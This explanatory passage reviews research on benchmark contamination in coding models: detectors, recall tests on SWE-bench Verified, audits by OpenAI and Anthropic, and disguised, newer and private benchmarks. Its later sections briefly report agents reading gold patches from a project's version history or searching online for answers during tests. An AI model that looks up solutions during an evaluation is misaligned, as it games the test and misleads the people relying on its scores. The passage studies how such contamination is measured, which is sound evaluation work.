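Averaging removes only random error. If the unseen datasets differ systematically from the training data, more examples make that difference clearer too. The unseen datasets here were newer than the models' training data, and an extra example may help more when a dataset contains unfamiliar names and subjects. In a second experiment, which partly answers this concern, the researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets they had chosen, and the scores rose above 90% each time. Since the datasets stayed the same, their age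 can't explain the rise. But fine-tuning is again recent and concentrated exposure, so the experiment doesn't show how high the score would be if a model had seen only a few copies early in pre-training.

A high score from this method doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training corpus. A model trained on some questions from the MMLU exam also had high scores on others it had not seen. Training on many exercises similar to those in a code benchmark could have the same effect. The method can't identify which tasks leaked, so researchers can't use it to remove them.

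Moderate scores are also hard to interpret. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, especially when their examples had little in common. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. When they applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks.

### Why the results differ

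The studies disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of exposure:

| Study | What the model had seen | Unseen comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Benchmark examples with copies in pre-training | Examples that resembled training data | Perplexity no better than chance |
| Li, Wei and colleagues | Functions in public pre-training corpora | Newer functions | AUC of 0.61 for perplexity, 0.80 for ReCaLL |
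| Shi and colleagues | Code files in pre-training | Matched files from the same source | Average AUC of 0.56 for Python, 0.59 for Java |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | APPS tasks, one to five recent passes | Other APPS tasks | F1 of 70% to 90%, after filtering |
| Zhao and colleagues | Benchmark tasks, 10 or 20 recent passes | Other tasks from the same benchmarks | AUC of 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Zawalski and colleagues | Whole datasets in pre-training | Newer datasets | AUC of 99.9% for whole datasets |

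Detectors work well at identifying single tasks that a model was trained on recently and repeatedly, but poorly on ordinary code seen once in pre-training. This fits the earlier experiments on forgetting, in which the effect of a few copies faded as training continued. A detector might therefore catch a developer who fine-tuned on a benchmark but miss a solution that entered the pre-training corpus through GitHub, so a negative result would be weak evidence that a task is clean.

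### Models that reveal no probabilities

Perplexity, Min-K% Prob, ReCaLL and CoDeC all need the probability of each token in a text that the researcher supplies. These probabilities are easy to get from a model with public weights, even if its training data is secret. Some commercial services return probabilities only for text their model generates. Zhao and colleagues' classifier can use those probabilities because it calculates perplexity on the model's own solutions, but it is not designed for services that return only text.

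Li, Fan and colleagues also tested a version of SrDetection that needs only text. The model receives the beginning of the original task and of each altered version, and writes the rest. The method measures the share of seven-token runs in each completion that also appear in the true ending, and flags the task if the original gets the highest share. After one pass through the data, F1 was 53% for Qwen and 50% for Llama, close to guessing. After five passes, it rose to 82% and 79%.

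This version flagged 7.9% of HumanEval for the public models Llama 3.1 8B, StarCoder2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. That is no more than the 9% we would expect by chance if the original and the ten altered versions were equally easy to complete.

Shi and colleagues tested two other methods that only query the model, and both had an average AUC of 0.49. A third, which measures how much the model's answers vary, averaged 0.52. For a model that returns only text, none of these methods reliably identifies individual examples from pre-training. Researchers can instead test whether the model reproduces a benchmark's solutions or other details it is unlikely to have guessed.

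## Testing whether models can recall benchmark tasks

In a recall test, researchers ask a model about a benchmark task without showing it the code. If the model reproduces an unusual comment exactly, that is strong evidence that it saw the code in training. Correctly naming the file that needs fixing is weaker evidence, because someone who knows the project well could often guess it.

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, whose gold patches were public before the benchmark existed. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can learn a patch from the project's own code without seeing the benchmark.

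### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests are flawed, and models have seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to test whether they could recall benchmark tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. It could change its approach after each answer. After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong".

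A questioner that holds the answer can give it away. If GPT-5 named the function that the patch changes, and the tested model then repeated the name, the answer would prove nothing. OpenAI therefore had another judge model check each strong case for hints that revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published:

| Tested model | Information in the question | What the model reproduced |
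|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the description | The two lines that the gold patch adds to Django |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the subject of the change | A comment and four lines of code that the gold patch deletes from Astropy, an astronomy library |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | The file, the line numbers and both changed lines in Django |

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 produced the condition `if username is None or password is None`, which matches the gold patch exactly, even though the question had not mentioned the password. But GPT-5.2 put the new lines at the top of the function, while the gold patch puts them after the function looks for another field that a website uses in place of a username, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 had recalled the lines, but its fix would not work because it would reject a login that supplied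 only the email address and password.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code that was in Astropy before the fix, so a model trained only on the older version of that file could have quoted it too. The answer shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the gold patch.

Gemini's answer is the most convincing evidence of recall because the question contained nothing about the bug. However, a SWE-bench ID consists of a project's name and the number of a pull request (a programmer's proposal to change the project), so Gemini could have learned the pull request's contents from GitHub or from a copy of the benchmark. It gave the changed lines exactly but got the task's title slightly wrong, which weakly suggests that it memorized the code change better than the benchmark's text.

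OpenAI reports that every tested model reproduced a gold patch or specific wording for certain tasks, but it doesn't say how many tasks, and a few selected examples can't provide a contamination rate. OpenAI also doesn't report running the procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would show how often the judges wrongly find strong evidence of contamination. The nearest comparison is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the same procedure found fewer and weaker cases.

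### Tasks whose tests require unstated details

Recall matters most when a task's description leaves out something that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, but the description doesn't ask for a parameter with that name. A programmer could write a sensible solution that fails the tests because it calls the parameter something else.

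GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and OpenAI attributes the model's knowledge to the release notes. Whether the model passed this task probably depended on that knowledge. But Django's release notes could be in a model's training data even if SWE-bench was not.

To measure how common such tasks are, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single problem in SymPy,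 a mathematics library, but the tests check all three problems that the original pull request fixed.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, so it failed about 20 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 62 of the 82.

Memory is an obvious explanation, but a model can also sometimes guess a function's name from the project's conventions, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Some models may also have been able to look up the answer during the test. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a report that SWE-bench's test environment gave models access to the project's later history, including gold patches.

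### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them the text of an issue and the name of the project, then asking which file needed to change. The models could not see the project's code or a list of its files. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of tasks.

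Knowledge of the project can explain part of this. The research institute Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. One issue reports an error in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and includes a line of code that imports `linear_model`. A programmer who uses scikit-learn could guess the right folder from that line. In 27% of the tasks, the issue includes the correct path.

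Liang and colleagues therefore tried the same test on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, on 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and on 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. They also calculated each result without the issues that contained a file path or an import line:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
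|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 59% | 44% | 47% |
| Average of all ten models | 67% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Average without paths or imports | 59% | 57% | 39% | 37% |

In their abstract, Liang and colleagues give 53% as the highest score on other projects, but their chart shows 56%, for Claude Opus 4.

They conclude that the models have memorized individual tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's twelve projects. The evidence for that bias is weak, because the models averaged 50% on newer issues from those projects, the same as on other projects. Models that knew the twelve projects unusually well should have done better on the newer issues.

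The 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues from the same projects is harder to explain without memorization. But the newer issues could be more difficult, and some may involve files created or moved after the training data was collected. The smaller lead over other SWE-bench tasks may arise because reviewers kept tasks with clear descriptions for SWE-bench Verified.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether eight of the models could reproduce code. They deleted the functions that a gold patch changes and asked the model to write them again, using the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. The score was the share of five-token runs in the answer that also appeared in the fixed functions. Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. GPT-4.1 scored 8.3%, 6.1% and 6.0%, so the drop in score outside SWE-bench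 Verified varied greatly between models.

A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so a high overlap with the fixed version can come from memory of the older code. To check this, the researchers also compared the answers with the unfixed functions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few points closer to the fixed versions than to the unfixed ones. The models may have remembered the fixes, but they were also given the issue and may have used it to fix the bug.

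In the most direct test, the models received only the lines before each change, without the issue description, and had to continue the code. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. The lowest rate was 11.7%, for o3-mini. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no baseline for how often a model would match by chance. Some changes may be short enough to guess from the code above them.

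### Counting the tasks that models recall

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall across SWE-bench Verified before its experiment with rewritten repositories. Human experts split each issue into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The tested model first received the task's ID and a few pieces, then more in each round. It never saw the project's files, the gold patch or the tests.

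After each round, the experts looked for correct details in the answer that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They sorted the evidence into four levels:

- no valid recall
- the names of affected files, functions or other parts of the code
- the logic of the fix
- lines of the patch itself, or details of its tests

For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the last level.

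The 65% figure probably overstates how many tasks the models had seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with issues too new to be in the training data. In the test by Liang and colleagues, models named the right file for about half of the issues from projects outside the benchmark. Those models were given the whole issue, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a model clearly doesn't need to have seen a benchmark to name the right file.

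A model can also work out the logic of a fix from a detailed issue, and some issues state it outright. Song cites an earlier study in which the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches. On those tasks, a model that has memorized the patch may have little advantage over one that has only read the issue.

The 18%, or about 90 of the 500 tasks, is better evidence of exposure because exact patch lines and test details are much harder to infer. A one-line patch may still be easy to guess, however.

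### Comparing submitted solutions with the gold patch

Researchers can check whether the solutions a model submits in an ordinary test look copied, instead of questioning the model. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of a new benchmark. The benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which a model has to reorganize code without changing what it does, and 90 test-writing tasks. The reference solutions for the refactoring tasks come from public project histories, but experts wrote new task descriptions.

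The researchers used Jaccard similarity to compare the lines added by each passing refactoring or test-writing solution with the lines added by the gold patch. A copied patch would score close to 1. Refactoring solutions averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Test-writing solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

The share of added lines that match in the refactoring tasks is higher than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the similarity scores. If two patches each add 90 lines and have 60 in common, their similarity is 60/120, or 0.5, even though two-thirds of each patch is the same. But refactoring often means moving existing code, and 64% of these tasks specify the new code's interface, so two programmers working independently would write many of the same lines.

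The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember how a project's programmers solved a problem and still write its own version, and a few copied solutions can go unnoticed in an average. They also checked whether models had searched for the answers online. This happened in only 4 of 210 trials, and all four failed.

Song looked for a different sign of memory, a model giving the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions, including the three from OpenAI's examples. On each of the two Django tasks, it wrote the same patch all five times without reasoning beforehand, and the patch closely matched the gold patch. On the Astropy task, it wrote five different patches that were much less similar to the gold patch.

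Song reports that the method perfectly separated contaminated tasks from the others, but used the method's own scores to decide which tasks were contaminated. The comparison tasks were also chosen for being hard, whereas the two Django fixes change only two lines each. A model might write the same short fix every time because it is obvious. The results are consistent with recall on the Django tasks, but nine tasks and one model are too few to show that the method works.

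### How Anthropic screens its scores

Anthropic checks its own SWE-bench results with a more elaborate comparison, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized the solution. Signs of memorization include distinctive comments and identical code where other solutions were possible. Anthropic instructs the Claude model to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looks for comments copied word for word.

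If either check flags any attempt by any of the compared models, Anthropic removes the task for all of them. With a probability threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, its original lead was 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%), so at least 9.6 points remained.

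Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. The evidence supports this for copied code, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed to the 93.9%. Both models may have remembered useful facts that are hard to detect in a patch. For instance, a model has to remember one parameter's name to pass the `edit_only` task, but it can write the rest of the code without copying.

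The screen also gives some evidence that memorization helped Mythos Preview solve tasks. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks. A model that was better at hard tasks would produce the same pattern, especially if its correct solutions resembled the gold patches.

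In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end. It then submitted code with exactly the same helper functions as the patch. The model had probably seen the patch before, but recalling it doesn't prove that the model needed it to pass.

Anthropic gave much less detail when it released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month. In a footnote to the announcement, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench tasks and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. It did not publish the number of flagged tasks or the scores without them. Raghavendra and colleagues write that Anthropic left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores, but the footnote doesn't support that.

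Without those figures, readers can't apply the same check to a comparison between developers. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz objects for this reason to comparing Opus 4.7's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro with the 58.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### When a model recalls nothing

A model can fail a recall test even if the answer was in its training data many times. StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten perfect matches for one MBPP solution, yet the model wrote something else. The result also depends on the questions asked. GPT-5 could try many approaches over 15 turns, and a researcher who asks one direct question will probably find less. Developers may also train models not to reproduce long passages, which could hide what a model remembers without removing it.

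Tests of exact reproduction can miss partial memorization that still raises a score. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, o3-mini had the lowest scores for reproducing code from SWE-bench Verified, but it identified the right file for 68% of those tasks, compared with 52% of newer issues from the same projects. It may have memorized which file belonged to which issue without being able to reproduce the code.

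A recall rate is therefore closer to a minimum for exposure than an estimate of it. If a model recalls the patches for 90 of 500 tasks, it may also have seen many of the other 410. The earlier calculation of how far contamination can move a score needs a maximum, so the recall rate is of limited use there.

The effect on the score could also be much smaller than the recall rate suggests. If the model would have solved 60% of those 90 tasks without having seen them, recalling the patches added at most 36 solved tasks, or 7.2 points. Recall tests can't measure what share the model would have solved anyway, so researchers have to estimate it from the model's performance on comparable tasks where remembering the original solutions doesn't help.

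## Comparing scores on rewritten, newer and private tasks

Researchers who can't search a model's training data can change the test so that memorized solutions are less useful. They can rewrite old tasks, collect tasks newer than the model, or use private code that the model's developers are unlikely to have. A model that relied on memorized solutions should score lower on the new test. But a model that had memorized nothing could also score lower if the new test is harder, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of memorization from the effect of difficulty.

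### Rewriting a repository without changing what it does

After measuring recall on SWE-bench Verified, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave models disguised versions of the same tasks. They changed each task in four ways:

1. One language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has disappeared.
2. A program renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions.
3. The program shuffles the order of the definitions within a file.
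4. Another language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form but leaves the bug in place.

The renaming program splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere, so Django's `QuerySet` class becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. The files keep their real names on disk. A translator converts everything the model reads into the new names and converts the model's commands back before they run.

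Shuffling definitions can break a program, because a class has to come after any class it builds on. The researchers' tool therefore works out these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them. After shuffling or rewriting code, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the missing fix still failed. For each type of change, people also compared 100 random tasks with the originals.

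Each model attempted three differently disguised versions of every task. These are the average pass@1 scores:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | not tested |
| Names and paths changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | not tested |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | not tested |
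| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | not tested |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, isn't comparable with the others, because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks for which the recall experiment found the strongest signs of leakage.

Renaming lowered scores the most. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, all four changes together lowered the score little or no further than renaming alone. Rewording the issue made no difference to two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2 points, so the models don't seem to depend on the benchmark's exact wording. We would expect this if they had learned the projects from GitHub and not from copies of the benchmark.

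The models also needed more actions per task. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. More than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 and still submitted the same patch. The limit was 250 actions, so some models may have failed tasks they could have solved with a higher limit.

DeepSeek explored the most and lost the fewest points. A model's drop in score therefore partly reflects how thoroughly it explores, so we can't use the drop to rank models by how much they have memorized.

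### Why the newer tasks matter as a control

The new names could make a project harder to understand, even for a reader who had never seen it before. `LedgerSuite`, for example, is a poor name for a set of database queries. If the names do have this effect, the lower scores would not show whether a model had memorized the original project.

To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied the full disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model can't have memorized those fixes, so if the disguise made tasks harder in general, its score should have fallen there too. It scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions, equivalent to 19 of the 110 tasks. Without this result, the experiment would show only that models do worse on disguised code.

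The control is still fairly weak because it covers one model, which solved only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the tasks reduced the number GPT-5.4-mini solved by about 24%. The same proportional drop from 19 would be four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

The two sets of tasks also come from different projects. The name `QuerySet` helps a programmer or model familiar with Django, even when the bug is new. Renaming removes this legitimate advantage along with any advantage from remembering the gold patch. The legitimate advantage is smaller in less famous projects, so renaming removes less of it. Consistent with this, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the disguise created more extra work in popular, long-established projects. A better control would use new issues from the same twelve projects, like those that Liang and colleagues collected for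 their recall test. The experiment is good evidence that models rely on familiarity with a repository, but weaker evidence that they rely on memorized fixes.

### Rewriting short functions

An earlier experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that rewriting a task can change its difficulty. They used CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short functions whose return values the model has to predict. They renamed variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, added conditions that are always true, and replaced numbers with arithmetic expressions, such as 5 with 7 − 2. GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 53.6% to 51.8% when variables were renamed `var1`, `var2` and so on, but it fell to 34.5% when numbers were replaced with arithmetic expressions.

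Those sums add arithmetic to a task that already requires tracing code step by step, so a model with no memory of the benchmark would probably do worse too. The scores also cover different sets of functions, since the original score includes all 800, but only 455 had numbers to replace and only 306 had `for` loops. Functions with loops may already have been harder. The researchers checked that the new code resembled the old, but similar code can still be much harder to trace.

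Their training experiment is more convincing because it tested the same functions before and after training, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5-Coder model on CRUXEval for 20 passes, which roughly tripled its score on the original functions but made almost no difference on versions with random variable names, replaced numbers and changed loops. A thorough rewrite can therefore remove most of the benefit of memorizing the original, even if it also makes the test harder.

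### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a solution written after its training data was collected. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming contest problems came out, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live apply the same idea to GitHub issues and keep adding new ones.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds issues and their fixes on GitHub, builds a working copy of each project and checks that its tests run. It produced more than 21,000 Python tasks, most intended for training. The public leaderboard uses a smaller set, grouped by month, which Andriushchenko (2026) puts at 860 tasks. The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself with the same simple agent and the same instructions, partly because other teams often tune their agents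 on SWE-bench tasks.

Results from early 2026 show how much scores can vary between batches. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.9% and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, at 42.1%. In the February update, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, they scored 65.3% and 62.8%. These increases of 12 and 21 points are as large as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to contamination, but nothing suggests that either model had learned the February tasks. The new tasks may have been easier. AI Productivity also reports that the SWE-rebench team had removed an 80-step limit and taken the worked demonstrations out of the instructions.

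The February update had only 57 tasks, so for a score near 65%, the choice of tasks alone creates a standard error of up to about 6 points. The top six models all scored between 60.9% and 65.3%. AI Productivity notes that the leading models score about the same on SWE-bench but spread over nearly 6 points on SWE-rebench, and takes this as a clue to how some of them got their SWE-bench scores, but a spread that small could easily be due to chance. The next update combined tasks from March, April and part of May into one batch of 110, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

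### How dates can mislead

A new repository can contain old code, and a fix from 2026 may use an approach that another project published years earlier.

The date when a model's training data ends is also uncertain. Developers usually give one cutoff date for several stages of training, and later stages may include newer material. Chen, Yang and colleagues used only tasks created after the model's release, which is safer than relying on the stated cutoff. Even then, a commercial model may have seen the tasks if its developer updated it without changing its name, or may find them if it can search the web during the test.

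A batch of new tasks that is clean for one model may be in the training data of its successor. Xu and colleagues, for example, found far more partial matches for LiveCodeBench problems in a 2025 web crawl than in older web data. To compare the two models fairly, researchers have to test both on tasks newer than either, which leaves fewer tasks and larger statistical errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that newer benchmarks also cover fewer kinds of problems than large, mature repositories do.

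### Code under copyleft licences

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to use code that developers would not have trained on. Their benchmark, created at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public copyleft repositories | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public copyleft repositories | Scale AI |
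| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from startups | Scale AI, which publishes the scores |

A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone copy and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program built on it must do so under the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that these terms create a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data.

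Selecting repositories by licence does not keep all copyleft code out of training data. *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined six public datasets that were built from repositories selected by licence and used to train 53 models. Of their 514 million files, 38 million (7.4%) were exact copies of code under strong copyleft licences, and such copies made up at least 5% of every dataset.

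A repository's licence doesn't necessarily apply to every file in it. If a programmer copies a GPL file into a project with a permissive licence, a filter that checks only the project's licence will let it through. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) reports that some files labelled permissive in The Stack v2 can be traced to restrictive licences using another index of public code.

Some of the 38 million matches may be permissively licensed files that a copyleft project had borrowed, since an exact match doesn't show who copied from whom. But Popescu also found 16 million files whose opening comment placed them under a copyleft licence, which is more direct evidence.

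This shows that copyleft code gets into training data even when the builders try to keep it out, though not that the repositories in SWE-bench Pro were in any of those datasets. The developer of a closed corpus may not filter by licence at all. Popescu's own evaluation dataset, The Heap, uses copyleft code in 57 languages and also excludes duplicates of code in several open training datasets. This helps researchers test models trained on those datasets, but it can't show whether a closed corpus contains the same code.

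OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, after its recall tests found less contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete gold patch from SWE-bench Pro. The licences may be one reason, but patch length may be another, since a model is much less likely to reproduce a long patch perfectly than a short one, even if it has seen it. Gold patches in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

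### Private code and held-out tasks

The commercial set offers stronger protection because its code was never public. Models score lower on it, but the published gap can be misleading. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists two public-set scores for GPT-5, 41.8% and about 23%. Some of the leaderboard runs had a cost limit and at most 50 turns, while others had no cost limit and 250 turns. Much of the 26-point gap between the sets therefore probably comes from these different limits.

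Pairs of scores from more similar runs show smaller gaps. The 2025 scores below come from Scale Labs. The newer commercial scores come from copies of Scale's private leaderboard, published by the software vendor Morph and, for Claude Opus 4.6, by Wombatech:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 run) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 run) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
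| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

Every model did worse on private code. Contamination of the public set could explain this, but so could the private code being harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues explain it. Differences between models are more informative because all of them faced the same tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's, and harder tasks alone would not obviously cause such a large gap. But the commercial scores have margins of error of up to 6 points each, so chance could account for most of the gap.

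The held-out set can help reveal whether a developer trained on the 731 published tasks themselves, because that would raise the model's score only on the public set. Similar scores on both sets would suggest that this hadn't happened. They wouldn't rule out that the model had learned the fixes from GitHub, since the repositories in both sets are public.

Benchmark creators can avoid reusing old fixes by having people write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 change requests that engineers wrote for public projects, with reference solutions that stay secret. Pigott released 24 of the tasks and held back the other 76. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. We can't compare these scores with pass@1 on older benchmarks, because the grading gives partial credit and Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult.

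Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of tasks from private company codebases. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That reverses their order in Pigott's results, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so each is worth 10 percentage points.

Benchmark creators who publish their tasks can still make accidental training less likely. They can put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every benchmark file so that model developers can filter out any document that contains it. They can also release the files in a password-protected archive, which web crawlers can't read. OpenAI recommends both. Neither helps if someone reposts a solution without the string, or if the gold patch was already in a project's public history.

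### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI did not blame contamination in the post.

The audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in their working environments, and a researcher, who had the final say, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Some tests demanded details that the description left out, while others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed,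 so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some of the 57-point rise, from 23.3% to 80.3%, probably came from better set-ups rather than better models or memorized tasks. The 23.3% matches Scale Labs' early result for GPT-5, which scored 41.8% in a different, later run. The 80.3% matches a score that Wombatech lists for Claude Fable 5, which the model's developer tested with its own agent.

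Contamination may help a model pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so if 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of those. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks, which a model could pass with a partial fix. That leaves at least 36 passed tasks with other faults, such as tests for unstated requirements. A model might pass some of these by following the project's conventions or by reproducing the original code from its training data, and OpenAI's audit doesn't distinguish between the two.

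Outsiders could not have carried out this audit on the commercial set because they can't see its tasks. Keeping tasks secret protects them from being used in training, but it also hides errors in them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of audits and leakage checks, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists.

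### What a score gap can be attributed to

A model may score lower on a new test because it hasn't memorized the solutions. The tasks may also be harder, the projects less familiar or the run settings different, and small sets of tasks add random error.

Of the factors that affect scores, the test settings are the easiest for researchers to control. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, ran every model with the same agent program. Researchers also have to keep models from finding the answers during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, altered the official SWE-bench Pro environment because agents could read the solutions in the project's version history. Finding a solution this way raises a model's score even if the model hasn't memorized it.

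Difficulty is harder to control, but a second model can help if its training ended before either set of tasks existed. Suppose one batch of tasks dates from March and another from September. Model A's training data ends in June, so it may have seen the March fixes, while model B's ends in January:

| | March tasks | September tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

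Suppose model A, which could have been trained on a March batch of tasks but not a September batch, scores 15 points lower on the September tasks. Model B, which is older than both batches, scores 10 points lower. Model B can't have memorized either batch, so its drop suggests that the September tasks are harder. The other 5 points of model A's drop could come from exposure to the March tasks. This calculation assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model is much stronger. It also requires a capable model that is older than both batches. No such model exists for SWE-bench Verified, whose gold patches were public before any model could solve more than a few of its tasks.
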